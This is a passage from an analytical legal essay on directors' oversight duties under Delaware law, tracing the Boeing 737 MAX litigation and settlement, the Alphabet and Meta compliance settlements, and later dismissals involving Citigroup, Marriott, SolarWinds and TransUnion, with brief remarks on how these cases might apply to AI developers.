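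In July 2018 the test and evaluation department warned senior executives in a letter that schedule pressure and its pilots' declining experience were eroding safety margins. The director of employee relations forwarded the letter to a senior officer, Boeing's chief engineer, but described it as mainly a request for better pay and benefits. None of these complaints reached the board.

Zurn contrasted Boeing with six airlines, including Delta, United and Southwest, that had board-level safety oversight. The comparison isn't exact, because airlines operate aircraft and don't build them, but it makes it harder to argue that nobody in the industry considered aircraft safety a matter for directors. Weil Gotshal, a law firm that advises boards, warned clients that a court may hold the lack of a safety committee against a company whose peers have one.

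### From the first crash to the first safety committee

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air Flight 610 crashes into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. |
| 5 November | Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and chairman, first writes to the directors about the crash. His half-page email calls the fleet safe and doesn't mention MCAS. |
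| 7 November | The FAA declares an unsafe condition and orders new instructions for pilots. |
| 12 and 13 November | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that Boeing withheld information about the new system from airlines and pilots. Muilenburg tells the directors that this is "categorically false" and blames the Lion Air crew. |
| 23 November | The directors hold their first call about the crash. Attendance is optional and nobody takes minutes. |
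| 16 and 17 December | The board discusses the crash at a scheduled meeting for the first time. The agenda allots five minutes to a legal memo that covers it among other matters, and five more to eight "watch items", one of them delays in delivering the 737 MAX. |
| 25 February 2019 | The board decides to delay any investigation of its own until the regulators finish, or until it thinks one appropriate. |
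| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. |
| 12 March | Muilenburg tells the directors that other countries are grounding the aircraft because of "public/political pressure". |
| 13 March | The FAA grounds the 737 MAX. The board then holds a call on whether Boeing should do so itself. |
| 4 April | The board sets up its first committee on airplane safety. |

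The optional call in November is the hardest event to interpret. In the invitation, Muilenburg explained that many directors had plans with family and friends that weekend. The executives' talking points for the call explained MCAS, acknowledged that bad sensor data had contributed to the crash, and described a planned software update. They also claimed that existing procedures already covered what pilots should do, and that the FAA's acting head thought the aircraft was safe. There are no minutes to show how much of this anyone said or how many directors were listening.

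The talking points, as Zurn describes them, left out the FAA's estimate, made soon after the first crash, that the existing fleet would suffer a fatal MCAS crash every two or three years unless Boeing changed the software. Boeing's own analysis supported this estimate. On the facts alleged, management told the directors that the aircraft was safe and did not brief them on this risk.

Muilenburg's monthly reports to the board were similar. In January 2019 he gave the accident investigation one paragraph before turning to orders, deliveries and cash. In February he didn't mention the crash, though he referred to a software "enhancement" and noted that Boeing's shares had closed at a record high. By then he and the general counsel, Michael Luttig, knew about messages from 2016 in which the chief technical pilot wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Boeing gave the messages to the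 Department of Justice that month but didn't give them to the FAA until October.

Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins proposed devoting an entire board meeting to quality. He reminded David Calhoun, the lead director, of their time on the board of the medical device maker Medtronic, where every meeting had begun with a review of product quality and safety, before finances. Calhoun forwarded the messages to Muilenburg, who replied that he had already added safety data to his board reports, but the data he had just added covered workplace injuries and near misses.

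The board then quickly changed its practice. At its meeting on 28 and 29 April, it spent about two and a quarter hours on the 737 MAX and for the first time critically examined MCAS, the certification process and pilot training. The heads of engineering and of safety at the commercial aircraft division also presented to the directors that month, which neither had done before.

The new committee, chaired by a retired admiral, Edmund Giambastiani, held eighteen sessions with experts, though he was the only director present at more than half of them. In May it became the first board committee to formally request information about the cause of the crashes. In June he proposed sending the Safety Review Board's reports to the audit committee and then to the full board. On 26 August the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the design, manufacture and certification of Boeing's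 products. On 30 September it created a Product and Services Safety Organization to investigate employees' safety concerns and cases of undue pressure, which gave those concerns their first route to the board. Boeing had this structure when a door plug came off another 737 MAX in January 2024 and stockholders sued again.

### Why updates from management were not a system

Zurn treated airplane safety as mission-critical for Boeing, as food safety had been for Blue Bell, and said little about the difference between a company with one product and a company with many. She found the allegations about Boeing "remarkably similar" to the failings that the Delaware Supreme Court had listed in *Marchand*. Boeing's board allegedly had no committee responsible for airplane safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring management to report on it. Managers also allegedly knew of serious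 warning signs that never reached the directors. Zurn said that boards didn't have to follow the *Marchand* list and could design their own systems.

The directors' lawyers argued that the board did have a system, and that Muilenburg's messages after the crash were part of it. At the hearing, Zurn asked for any example of the board telling management that it expected safety reports. Joshua Rabinovitz, for the defendants, couldn't point to a written protocol but argued that the practice of reporting was evidence of a protocol. When she asked whether this protocol appeared only when management chose to raise an issue, he agreed that it did for specific safety issues. He also accepted that nothing in the record suggested anyone had briefed the board on MCAS before the first crash. He said Muilenburg took a week to send his first email because the crash had happened overseas and in water.

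His answers came close to conceding the point, because a reporting system is useful partly for what directors can conclude when they hear nothing. A quarter without a report is some evidence that there was no serious safety problem, but only if managers must report every such problem. Zurn similarly wrote that an effective system allows directors to trust their officers unless a red flag comes through it. Muilenburg decided whether and when to write and what to include, and the messages he sent were, in Zurn's words, "one-sided at best and false at worst". He also chaired the board, but the defendants didn't argue that his knowledge counted as the whole board's.

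The directors also cited the audit committee, which handled "risk" in general and had responded to the FAA's questions about battery fires on an earlier aircraft, the 787 Dreamliner. They pointed to board slides that described safety as an "enduring value" and to their tours of Boeing's factories. Zurn thought these occasional references to safety fell well short of the oversight *Marchand* required.

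The directors' best argument was that they had tracked the FAA's long certification review of the 737 MAX. A board of former executives and politicians can't check flight-control software, so it seems reasonable for them to give weight to a specialist regulator. Zurn rejected the argument because *Marchand* had already held that complying with a regulator's rules doesn't show that the board has its own oversight system, and because the directors had tracked certification mainly to see when they could start selling the aircraft. The argument also seems weak because, on the facts alleged, the FAA relied on what Boeing told it, and Boeing's staff had kept the changes to MCAS from it. The directors therefore couldn't learn from certification what their own employees were hiding.

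The plaintiffs also had to show bad faith. *Marchand* allows a court to infer it from the missing structures, and Zurn did so. She also thought the directors' own words proved it directly, relying on Collins's messages and newspaper interviews in which Calhoun described the board's oversight. Calhoun had claimed that the board met very quickly after the Lion Air crash, helped evaluate the risk and considered grounding the aircraft. On the facts alleged, these claims were all false, and Zurn took them as evidence that at least Calhoun knew what the board should have been doing.

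This direct evidence seems weaker than she suggests. Collins wrote after both crashes, and said in the same message that he didn't believe Boeing had a systemic quality problem. His memories of Medtronic show that he and Calhoun had seen a better system before 2018. But the plaintiffs claimed that nine of the twelve directors in office when they first sued faced likely liability, and for most of them the case for bad faith still depended on inferring it from missing structures. Weinstein and colleagues also point out that the court used Collins's suggestions for improvement as evidence of the board's bad faith, which might make a cautious director reluctant to put such suggestions in writing.

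### The first crash as a red flag

Second-prong claims normally concern a board that had a reporting system, but the plaintiffs argued that Boeing's board had none and also ignored a red flag. Zurn didn't decide whether the two claims could be combined. For the second claim, she assumed that the board had a system, as the directors argued, and found that they had ignored the Lion Air crash.

The directors did not need an internal system to learn of this problem, as they might have with an accounting fraud that stays hidden until someone reports it. Newspapers around the world covered the crash, and within two weeks the *Wall Street Journal* had described MCAS and the missing pilot training. The directors knew of that article. According to the complaint, they accepted Muilenburg's denial without question, treated the crash as a public relations and litigation problem, and formally put off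 an investigation in February, thirteen days before the second aircraft crashed.

The directors can make a stronger argument on the second prong than on the first. They received several updates, held a call, and considered an investigation before deciding to wait for the regulators. Companies often wait, partly to avoid interfering with an official inquiry, and courts usually defer to a decision that directors actually made. Zurn distinguished the alleged behaviour from a failed attempt to deal with a red flag, because the board hadn't tested even the little information it had while the aircraft kept flying. But she also wrote that the board "was aware or should have been aware" that its response fell short. "Should have been aware" describes negligence, and under *Stone* directors are liable only if they knew. At a trial, the plaintiffs would have needed to prove that the directors knew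 their response fell short.

### What Zurn inferred from missing records

Much of the case depended on the absence of documents. Following earlier Delaware decisions, Zurn inferred that if Boeing hadn't produced a document that would help its directors, the document didn't exist, because a company has every reason to hand over such documents. She found no sign in the production that any director had asked for or received additional written information about MCAS, the sensor, pilot training or how Boeing had obtained certification. The defendants added 88 exhibits of their own, and she concluded that these supported the plaintiffs.

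The inference is weaker where Boeing redacted the text. It redacted all of the four-page legal memo that the board had five minutes to consider in December 2018. It also redacted large parts of some board minutes and everything under the heading "Lion Air Accident" in a report that Luttig gave the audit committee in February 2019. The usual reason is legal privilege, which protects a lawyer's confidential advice from disclosure. The redacted text may have included a frank account of MCAS, or it may have dealt only with lawsuits. Boeing couldn't keep it secret and also use it to show that its directors were well informed. If a company's safety news reaches the board mainly through its lawyers, the directors may struggle to prove that they received it.

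Weil Gotshal concluded from the ruling that if an agenda allots five minutes to a subject, a court will assume the directors spent five minutes on it, and that if a presentation mentions safety in passing, a court may infer they discussed it only in passing. These inferences apply at the motion-to-dismiss stage. At a trial, the directors could have testified about conversations that nobody wrote down.

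### The claims that failed

The plaintiffs also sued Boeing's officers, including the chief engineer, the chief compliance officer and the head of the commercial aircraft division, for consciously or at least carelessly failing to run a safety programme and then concealing the risks. Zurn dismissed these claims because the plaintiffs hadn't explained in their complaint why the board couldn't fairly decide whether to sue its own executives. They never suggested that the officers controlled the directors, and they didn't respond to the defendants on this point in their brief.

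The defendants had also argued that Delaware didn't recognise oversight claims against officers, but Zurn didn't need to decide that. Most of the people who allegedly had the safety information and failed to pass it on were no longer defendants, while the directors who hadn't received it remained in the case.

The plaintiffs also lost their claim over Muilenburg's departure. The board had dismissed him in December 2019 but called it a resignation and later a retirement, which let him keep unvested shares and similar awards worth about $38.6 million. The plaintiffs claimed that the directors were buying his silence about how little they had overseen. Zurn found nothing in the records suggesting that he planned to speak out against them, and thought that avoiding another public fight was a legitimate business reason for the payment.

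### What a trial would have had to decide

The parties settled before trial, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith or found that better reporting to the board would have prevented either crash.

It is hard to show that the board's failure caused the deaths in the first crash. If Boeing had created a safety committee in 2011 and sent it every report from the Safety Review Board, the committee would probably have read the conclusion of Boeing's 2014 assessment that MCAS wasn't a "safety-critical system", and later that a dangerous failure was nearly inconceivable. A director would have discovered the problem only by questioning the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds, or by asking why the software depended on one sensor. A Boeing engineer did ask about the single sensor in 2015. A committee that heard directly from engineers might have learned of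 his question, but it might equally have accepted a manager's answer.

The link is stronger for the second crash. By then, Boeing and the FAA both had an estimate of how often the aircraft would crash if nobody fixed the software, and a director who asked for the risk analysis could have seen it. Muilenburg later said that if Boeing had known then what it knew afterwards, "we would have grounded right after the first accident". His statement gives the plaintiffs some support, although he was speaking in hindsight and had an interest in blaming a lack of information. But the FAA had the same estimate and let the aircraft keep flying for four months. Better-informed directors might have grounded the fleet sooner, or might have followed the regulator and waited for the software update.

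## Reforms written into settlements, 2020 to 2025

Boeing's directors and the two pension funds signed a settlement on 5 November 2021, two months after Zurn let the main claim go ahead. Insurers would pay Boeing $237.5 million, and Boeing would follow new rules on who sits on its board and which safety reports the directors receive. In 2025 Alphabet settled an oversight suit over antitrust law, and Meta settled one over user privacy. Both companies develop AI, though neither suit was about AI safety. The Boeing and Alphabet settlements required the kind of reporting systems that stockholders had accused each board of lacking.

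### Why the two sides settle

After losing their motion to dismiss, Boeing's directors faced a trial about what they had known. In her ruling, Zurn wrote that, on the facts alleged, the board had lied publicly about how it monitored the 737 MAX's safety. According to one JD Supra commentary, remarks like this may have encouraged a settlement, though outsiders can't know. *Boeing Settles Shareholder Litigation*, also on JD Supra, argues that the evidence at a trial would have further damaged the company's finances and reputation.

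The case against Meta's directors was the first Caremark claim to reach trial, in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The stockholders accused the board of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations at Facebook, and of agreeing to pay federal regulators $5 billion to shield the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from personal liability. They originally sought at least $7 billion. The parties settled for $190 million after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg took the stand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

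Insurers paid in both cases. ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 MAX Settlement* quotes the Boeing agreement, under which the insurers pay Boeing on the directors' behalf. Directors' insurance usually excludes deliberate wrongdoing once a final court ruling establishes it. By settling without admitting fault, directors avoid the risk of a bad-faith finding that could leave them to pay personally.

Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that sued Boeing's directors, calls the $237.5 million settlement the largest in cash for a Caremark claim in a Delaware court. It was only a little over 1% of the $20 billion that Boeing estimated the 737 Max affair had cost it. The stockholders' lawyers asked for nearly $30 million in fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*.

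Scott+Scott, the law firm that sued Alphabet's directors, listed several reasons for stockholders to settle in its *Co-Lead Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025). Most Caremark claims fail because the plaintiffs can't show demand futility. If a claim survives, the company can appoint a special litigation committee, which may review the claim and ask the court to end the case. Even a win at trial would most likely bring only damages, because nobody has tested whether a court would order governance reforms of this kind after a verdict. A stockholder who mainly wants to change how the board works may therefore do better by settling than by winning at trial.

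Alphabet's directors settled without a ruling on whether the case could proceed. The parties paused the suit in April 2022 while the antitrust cases against Google went ahead, and Layn Phillips, a retired federal judge, mediated their negotiations. Phillips had also mediated the Boeing suit, several Wells Fargo suits and the suit over Facebook's privacy failures.

### What a judge checks, and who enforces the terms

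As in *Caremark*, each settlement needed a judge's approval because it would stop other stockholders from suing over the same events. Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action, Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* (2021) listed what Zurn would decide:

- whether the terms were fair, reasonable, adequate and in Boeing's best interests;
- whether to end the case and release the directors from the claims;
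- whether any objections had merit;
- how much to award the stockholders' lawyers.

The funds' lawyer counted one or two objectors at the hearing in February 2022, according to the transcript (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2022). Zurn approved the settlement the next month.

Federal courts on the west coast, where stockholders sued Alphabet's directors, apply a similar test. The judge weighs the strength of the claims and the cost and risk of continuing the lawsuit against what the settlement offers. The judge also considers how much evidence the lawyers have seen, their opinion of the deal and the stockholders' reaction. An appeals court has warned judges not to turn the settlement hearing into a rehearsal for the trial.

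The main weakness of the court's review is that both sides want the judge to approve the settlement. The directors want the claims released, and the stockholders' lawyers want a fee that depends partly on how valuable the reforms look. If no stockholder objects, the judge has to find the settlement's weak points herself. Chancellor Allen faced the same problem in *Caremark*, where nobody argued against the settlement.

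After a court approves a settlement, someone has to check whether the company keeps its promises. Judge Rita Lin kept control over how Alphabet's settlement is implemented and enforced when she entered final judgment in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). The stockholders who signed it can therefore return to her court if they have evidence of a breach, but the progress report that the agreement requires goes to Alphabet's own directors. The tobacco company Altria accepted stricter oversight, by a court-designated monitor, when it settled a suit over vaping by young people.

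### What Boeing agreed to

Zurn (2026), in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, her ruling in the later suit over the door plug, summarised the 2021 settlement, and Lieff Cabraser describe further terms. Together they give these commitments:

- An Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors oversees the safety of Boeing's aerospace products and services.
- The Product and Services Safety Organization reports to that committee and to the chief engineer.
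- The chief aerospace safety officer and the chief compliance officer must also report to the committee.
- An ombudsperson receives employees' concerns about safety, and about interference in a programme through which the FAA delegates some of its work to Boeing.
- The board adds a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and keeps at least three directors with knowledge of these fields.
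- The bylaws separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.
- Boeing tells the public about its programmes to improve safety.

The settlement gave Boeing one year to add a director and required it to keep an ombudsperson for at least five years, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing directors agree to $237.5 million settlement over 737 MAX safety*.

Boeing's board had already created the permanent safety committee in August 2019 and the safety organisation a month later, more than two years before it signed the settlement. Lieff Cabraser say that Boeing would codify the separation of chief executive and chair, which suggests that it had already split the jobs. The settlement made these reforms harder to reverse, because dissolving a committee promised to a court is riskier for a board than dissolving one it set up voluntarily.

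The ombudsperson looks like the most important addition. The ombudsperson reports to an executive, the chief aerospace safety officer, but Ombuds Blog (2021) quotes two terms that also give the ombudsperson direct access to the safety committee. The ombudsperson must meet the committee at least once a year in executive session (normally a meeting without managers), and may contact it at any time if management isn't dealing adequately with a problem.

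The warnings from the Renton factory manager and the test department in 2018 never reached the board. An ombudsperson could have taken either one straight to the directors. Such reporting depends on employees trusting the ombudsperson enough to come forward, and on the ombudsperson being willing to bypass an executive.

### Alphabet and Meta compared with Boeing

Scott+Scott's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) details Alphabet's terms. Meta's terms are harder to establish. Insurance Journal (2025) described them from court filings, but PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures* reported that the public version of the agreement omits the specific reforms.

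| | Boeing, 2021 | Alphabet, 2025 | Meta, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $237.5 million from insurers to Boeing, less legal fees | At least $500 million of Alphabet's own money, spent on compliance | $190 million from insurers to Meta, less legal fees |
| Board committee | Aerospace Safety Committee, in place since 2019 | New Risk and Compliance Committee | None among the reported terms |
| Reporting line | Safety and compliance chiefs report to the committee, and the ombudsperson meets it every year | The committee receives periodic updates, and a council of senior executives assists it | Closer privacy monitoring and protection for employees who point out privacy failures |
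| Directors | One new expert, at least three in total, and a separate chair and chief executive | No new requirements | Code of conduct on conflicts of interest and obeying the law |
| Deadline and duration | New director within a year; ombudsperson for at least five years | Compliance changes within 12 months of final approval, for at least four years; spending over up to ten years | Reforms in place within 90 business days of the settlement taking effect |

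In their settlements, Boeing and Meta received payments from insurers, while Alphabet promised to spend its own funds on compliance staff and systems. Neither Alphabet's directors nor their insurers had to compensate the company for the alleged harm.

Scott+Scott negotiated three earlier settlements of this type. In 2020 Alphabet committed $310 million to reforms on harassment, discrimination and retaliation, including an advisory council of outside experts and company officers. The retailer L Brands committed $90 million to similar reforms after stockholders sued its founder, Leslie Wexner, and others. Altria committed $117 million to preventing vaping by young people and set up a steering committee of managers. After *Marchand*, a committee of managers does little to show that the directors have a reporting system unless someone must report its findings to the board.

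### How much of the $500 million was new

The D&O Diary's *Alphabet Settles Antitrust-Related Derivative Suit for $500 Million* (2025) led with the spending commitment, as many reports did. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), Judge Lin pointed out that Alphabet had promised to spend a total of $500 million rather than an additional $500 million, and asked how much it would have spent without the settlement. The company's lawyers replied in Alphabet's *Defendants’ Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that it didn't track all of its compliance spending centrally and couldn't answer precisely.

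*Transcript of Proceedings* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) records that, at the hearing a week later, Lin found it hard to believe that a company would promise such a sum without knowing what it already spent. She said that if she guaranteed her teenage son a $15 allowance after giving him $20 for ten years, he wouldn't value the promise very much.

Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, said the company had spent $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024 on RegReady, a programme that centralised compliance work previously done by separate units such as YouTube.

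Spread over ten years, $500 million is $50 million a year, less than Alphabet spent on its RegReady programme in 2024. Feldman expected the company to spend the money much faster, though he wouldn't promise it. RegReady also excluded much other compliance work, such as preventing money laundering through Google Pay. Lin concluded that Alphabet would probably spend far more than $500 million on compliance over the decade in any case, and Feldman agreed.

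In its motion five weeks later, Scott+Scott still described the commitment as nearly four times what Alphabet had spent on RegReady in the previous three years. That ratio is correct, but it compares ten years of spending with three, and the annual average would rise only from $43 million to $50 million.

Lin also doubted that the lawsuit had caused most of the other reforms. Alphabet had begun many of them around 2022, when governments were investigating it, and she thought the investigations were the more likely cause. Feldman said he didn't know whether the changes would have happened without the suit, but he was certain the company would never have accepted the board committee otherwise. Lin gave preliminary approval mainly because of the committee, and had the parties publish the transcript so that stockholders could see how little of the spending was new.

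Until then, Alphabet's audit committee had overseen both legal compliance and the accounts. Patrick Coughlin, who represented the stockholders, argued that audit committees naturally pay more attention to the accounts. Boeing's experience supports his argument, since its audit committee was responsible for risk in general but spent its time on production and finance.

The stipulation sets few requirements for what the new committee must be told. The committee must get "periodic updates" on the main risks, with no set frequency, and one progress report on the reforms within 18 months. Below the committee, a council that includes several of the chief executive's direct reports must meet at least quarterly, and a steering committee of vice presidents must meet at least six times a year. Scott+Scott's motion described direct reporting lines from the most senior compliance officials to the directors.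 The stipulation requires less than that. The council assists the committee, and other people may report to it. The committee's charter could specify what managers must send and when. If it doesn't, managers will keep much of the discretion over reporting that counted against Blue Bell's directors in *Marchand*.

Another term concerns Google Chat, where employees' messages could disappear after 24 hours. Alphabet must now keep the messages of any employee under a legal hold, an instruction to preserve evidence for a lawsuit or investigation. In its motion, Scott+Scott presented this as a guarantee that whistleblowers' warnings will be documented. But the duty begins only when the hold does, so an engineer's early warning could still disappear if nobody expects a lawsuit yet.

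### Informing directors and changing who they are

Required reports, an ombudsperson with access to the board and a dedicated committee all help information reach directors. They suit the failures alleged at Blue Bell and Boeing, where managers knew about a danger and the board didn't. They help less with a board like Clovis's, whose directors allegedly saw the bad figures and did nothing.

Lin questioned Alphabet's settlement because the complaint described a board that insiders had captured and that ignored the red flags it received. Coughlin replied that the board had ignored some warnings and never received others. The minutes recorded some warnings, including complaints and fines from the European Union, but nothing changed afterward. Many other decisions with obvious legal risks never got beyond the product teams. Lin accepted that the committee would help with the warnings that hadn't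 reached the board, but she found it hard to imagine any reform that would deal directly with capture by insiders.

Changing who sits on the board can help it oversee safety. An independent chair can put a subject on the agenda when the chief executive would prefer to leave it off. At Boeing, Muilenburg was both chair and chief executive while he was assuring the directors that the 737 MAX was safe. A director with an engineering background might also have questioned the design of MCAS.

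But expertise doesn't guarantee that directors will act. Several of Clovis's directors knew drug development well, and Slights counted that against them. The reported terms of the Meta settlement regulate directors' conduct but don't change the board's membership. Verus' *$190M Meta Settlement Signals New Era of Board Accountability in Data Privacy* adds that the settlement removes Zuckerberg's authority over certain board decisions, which would be a larger change, but Insurance Journal's account of the filings doesn't mention this.

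Coughlin suspected that technology companies had avoided compliance committees partly because they feared the legal risk of making directors responsible for hearing bad news. That fear has some basis, since directors who receive more red flags have more chances to be sued for ignoring one. But after *Marchand*, a board takes a bigger risk by arranging not to hear about a mission-critical problem.

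### Whether the reforms change how companies behave

Evidence on this is thin. To support Alphabet's settlement, Scott+Scott hired Evan Epstein, a law professor who specialises in corporate governance. He cited a law firm's survey of 150 large Silicon Valley companies, only one of which had a separate board compliance committee. Fewer than 7% of S&P 500 companies had one, mostly in heavily regulated industries.

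Epstein also relied on an academic study's prediction that a dedicated compliance committee would pursue compliance more vigorously than an audit committee with other work to do, and would have a clearer channel from the compliance staff. The survey shows that Alphabet agreed to something rare, and the prediction is plausible, but neither shows whether companies with such a committee break the law less often.

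The effect of these reforms on safety would be difficult to measure. Companies usually accept such terms after a scandal, when regulators are also pressing them to change. In 2021 Boeing made compliance commitments to the Department of Justice to resolve the criminal charge, and agreed with the FAA to supervise its suppliers more closely. If its safety record had then improved, it would have been hard to tell whether the shareholder settlement or one of these other two agreements was responsible. A company that has just had its worst year is also likely to do better in the next one, even without a new committee.

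Sceptics can point to the incentives and to Alphabet's concession that it might have adopted some of the measures without the lawsuit. Alphabet had also nearly met its ten-year, $310 million commitment from 2020 within five years. Feldman offered this as a sign that Alphabet takes such promises seriously, but it could equally mean that the target was low. Compliance Week's *Google’s $500M compliance overhaul may fall short amid antitrust fallout* questioned whether the 2025 reforms go far enough for a company that had lost two antitrust rulings in the previous year.

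Alphabet's main reply was that a guaranteed minimum has value even for a company that already spends more, because without one the company could cut its budget at any time. This seems right, though the guarantee matters most after regulators lose interest, and the governance terms are only certain to last four years. Alphabet also argued that if judges gave no credit for reforms made during negotiations, companies would delay useful changes until they had a signed deal. Delaware law already presumes that a timely lawsuit caused the benefits that followed, unless the evidence shows otherwise. This encourages early reform, but it also lets lawyers claim credit for changes that a regulator forced.

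The length of the negotiations is better evidence that the committee mattered. Phillips told the court that the two sides negotiated for more than a year over whether Alphabet's board needed one. A company is unlikely to resist a committee for that long if it expects the committee to have no effect, although Alphabet may have been worried about its directors' liability rather than changes to the business.

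Coughlin predicted that other technology companies would follow Alphabet, just as companies had strengthened their audit committees after the accounting fraud at Enron. But Congress had also passed legislation on audit committees after Enron, so the comparison doesn't show that one company's settlement can change an industry.

Boeing's record suggests a more limited effect. Before the second crash, its directors allegedly didn't regularly set aside meeting time for aircraft safety. After the reforms of 2019 and 2021, they discussed it at every board meeting, but a serious manufacturing failure still led to a door plug coming off one of its aircraft in January 2024.

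## Limits on oversight claims, 2021 to 2025

Directors are not necessarily liable when their company suffers a disaster, even a second one of the same kind. After the first Boeing ruling in September 2021, the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight suits against the directors of Marriott, SolarWinds, McDonald's and TransUnion. All four suits ended before trial, so their facts remain allegations. In the McDonald's case, the court also held that officers have oversight duties of their own. In 2025 the Delaware legislature narrowed the range of company records that stockholders can inspect before they sue.

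### Bad bets and broken laws

Many oversight suits fail because they concern business risk, the commercial hazards a company accepts in the hope of a return. Courts leave those hazards to directors' judgment. They treat the risk of breaking the law (legal compliance risk) differently, because directors aren't free to decide whether the company should obey the law.

The leading case on the distinction came out of the 2008 financial crisis. By late 2007, Citigroup had about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit). In January 2008 it announced a further $18.1 billion write-down for one quarter. Its stockholders claimed that the directors had ignored red flags. Most of these were public news, such as a 2005 column by the economist Paul Krugman about a housing bubble, the bankruptcies of subprime lenders, and cuts to the credit ratings of mortgage bonds.

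Chandler dismissed the oversight claims in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). The stockholders admitted that Citigroup had a board committee for audit and risk, which met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007. The warnings they cited showed that the mortgage market was getting worse, but not that anyone at the bank was breaking the law. He concluded that the stockholders were really complaining about a bad investment.

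A bank makes money by taking risks, and a huge loss can follow from a foolish decision or from a sensible one that had a small chance of going badly. Chandler thought it almost impossible for a court to tell which had happened, partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. He also asked why directors who were liable for failing to foresee the crash wouldn't be equally liable for failing to profit from it.

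In the Citigroup ruling, the judge left open the possibility that a claim about business risk could succeed "under some set of facts". Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009) described the ruling as both announcing a duty to oversee business performance and ending it. The firm had represented Citigroup, but its reading has held up well.

Some of the arguments Chandler rejected could easily come up again at an AI developer. The stockholders wanted a stricter standard for directors with financial expertise. He answered that expertise is relevant to what a director knew and understood, but that the plaintiff must still show bad faith. The stockholders also argued that Citigroup's role in the Enron scandal should have made the directors more alert. He saw no connection between Enron and subprime mortgages, and contrasted the case with a federal one in which the company had already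 been investigated for the same billing practices. By that logic, a second safety incident with the same cause as the first is much stronger evidence against a board than an unrelated one.

He also wrote, about allegedly misleading financial statements, that the "aspirational standard" in a company's internal documents doesn't determine whether its directors are liable. If courts extend this to frontier safety frameworks, a developer could violate its own framework without its directors breaching their duty. Directors who knew about the violation and understood the danger would face a greater risk of liability.

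It isn't obvious whether an AI release is a matter of business risk or legal compliance. Releasing a model before testers have finished in some ways resembles lending to a risky borrower, since the company accepts a chance of loss in return for earlier revenue. But the loss may fall on people outside the company, as it did at Blue Bell and Boeing, which were both subject to detailed safety laws. Where no law applies, directors can more easily describe the release as a business decision, though recent AI statutes now require some of this safety work.

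### Two hacked companies

Marriott bought the hotel group Starwood in 2016, when hackers were already inside Starwood's reservation system. Marriott announced the breach in November 2018 and estimated that it might affect up to 500 million guests. Stockholders accused Marriott's directors of failing to check Starwood's security before the purchase, leaving its weak systems running, and telling customers too late.

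Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed the suit in October 2021. The claim about the purchase was filed too late. The remaining claims also failed. The board and its audit committee had regularly heard about cybersecurity, and the company had brought in outside advisers. The directors had learned that Starwood didn't require its hotels to meet the payment card industry's security standards, but those standards were not law, and managers had told the board they were dealing with the problem.

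SolarWinds is a harder case because its directors did much less. The company sold software that needed access to the computer systems of its customers, including large companies and US government agencies. Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to its main product, Orion. The attack, discovered in December 2020, affected up to 18,000 customers, and the company's shares lost almost 40% of their value.

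According to the complaint, as summarised in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the full board did not discuss cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing in October 2018 and the discovery of the attack. Two board committees had some responsibility for cybersecurity. One heard a single briefing, in February 2019, at which managers stressed how serious the risk was and reported that the company had used its incident response process 94 times in 2018. The slides listed another discussion for a later January meeting, but that discussion never took place. Neither committee reported to the full board about cybersecurity. In November 2019 an outsider told the company's technical staff that the password "solarwinds123" was in use there, but apparently no one told the directors.

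Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for a company like this. He dismissed the claim anyway, for three reasons:

- The stockholders hadn't credibly alleged that SolarWinds itself broke the law. Criminals had attacked it, and how much to spend on keeping criminals out is ordinarily a business decision.
- The board had at least a minimal system for reporting on risk, including cybersecurity.
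- The directors hadn't ignored red flags serious enough to suggest that they were knowingly neglecting their duty.

The Securities and Exchange Commission had issued guidance in 2018 on disclosing cybersecurity risks, and the New York Stock Exchange had guidelines for directors, but neither specified how secure SolarWinds's software had to be. Glasscock wrote that no case had yet imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2022), but he left open whether one could (Proskauer, *SolarWinds*). The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in May 2023 for the reasons he had given (SC Media, 2023).

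The SolarWinds decision looks lenient compared with Blue Bell. One briefing in more than two years is hardly a regular process, and a board that never hears from its committees learns very little. The cases differ partly because SolarWinds' directors had assigned oversight to committees, at least on paper, and partly because food safety law bound Blue Bell. I expect the second difference to matter more at AI developers. If outsiders steal a model, the developer can say that it was the victim of a crime, like SolarWinds. That defence is much weaker if the developer's own agent breaks into another company's computers, because the developer may itself have broken the law.

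### TransUnion and the board that tries badly

A clear legal duty doesn't make an oversight case easy to win, because the plaintiff must still show bad faith. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, agreed in 2017 to an order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, over how it marketed credit scores to consumers. The regulator later decided the company wasn't complying and sued it in 2022. Stockholders then sued the directors for allegedly letting the company violate the order.

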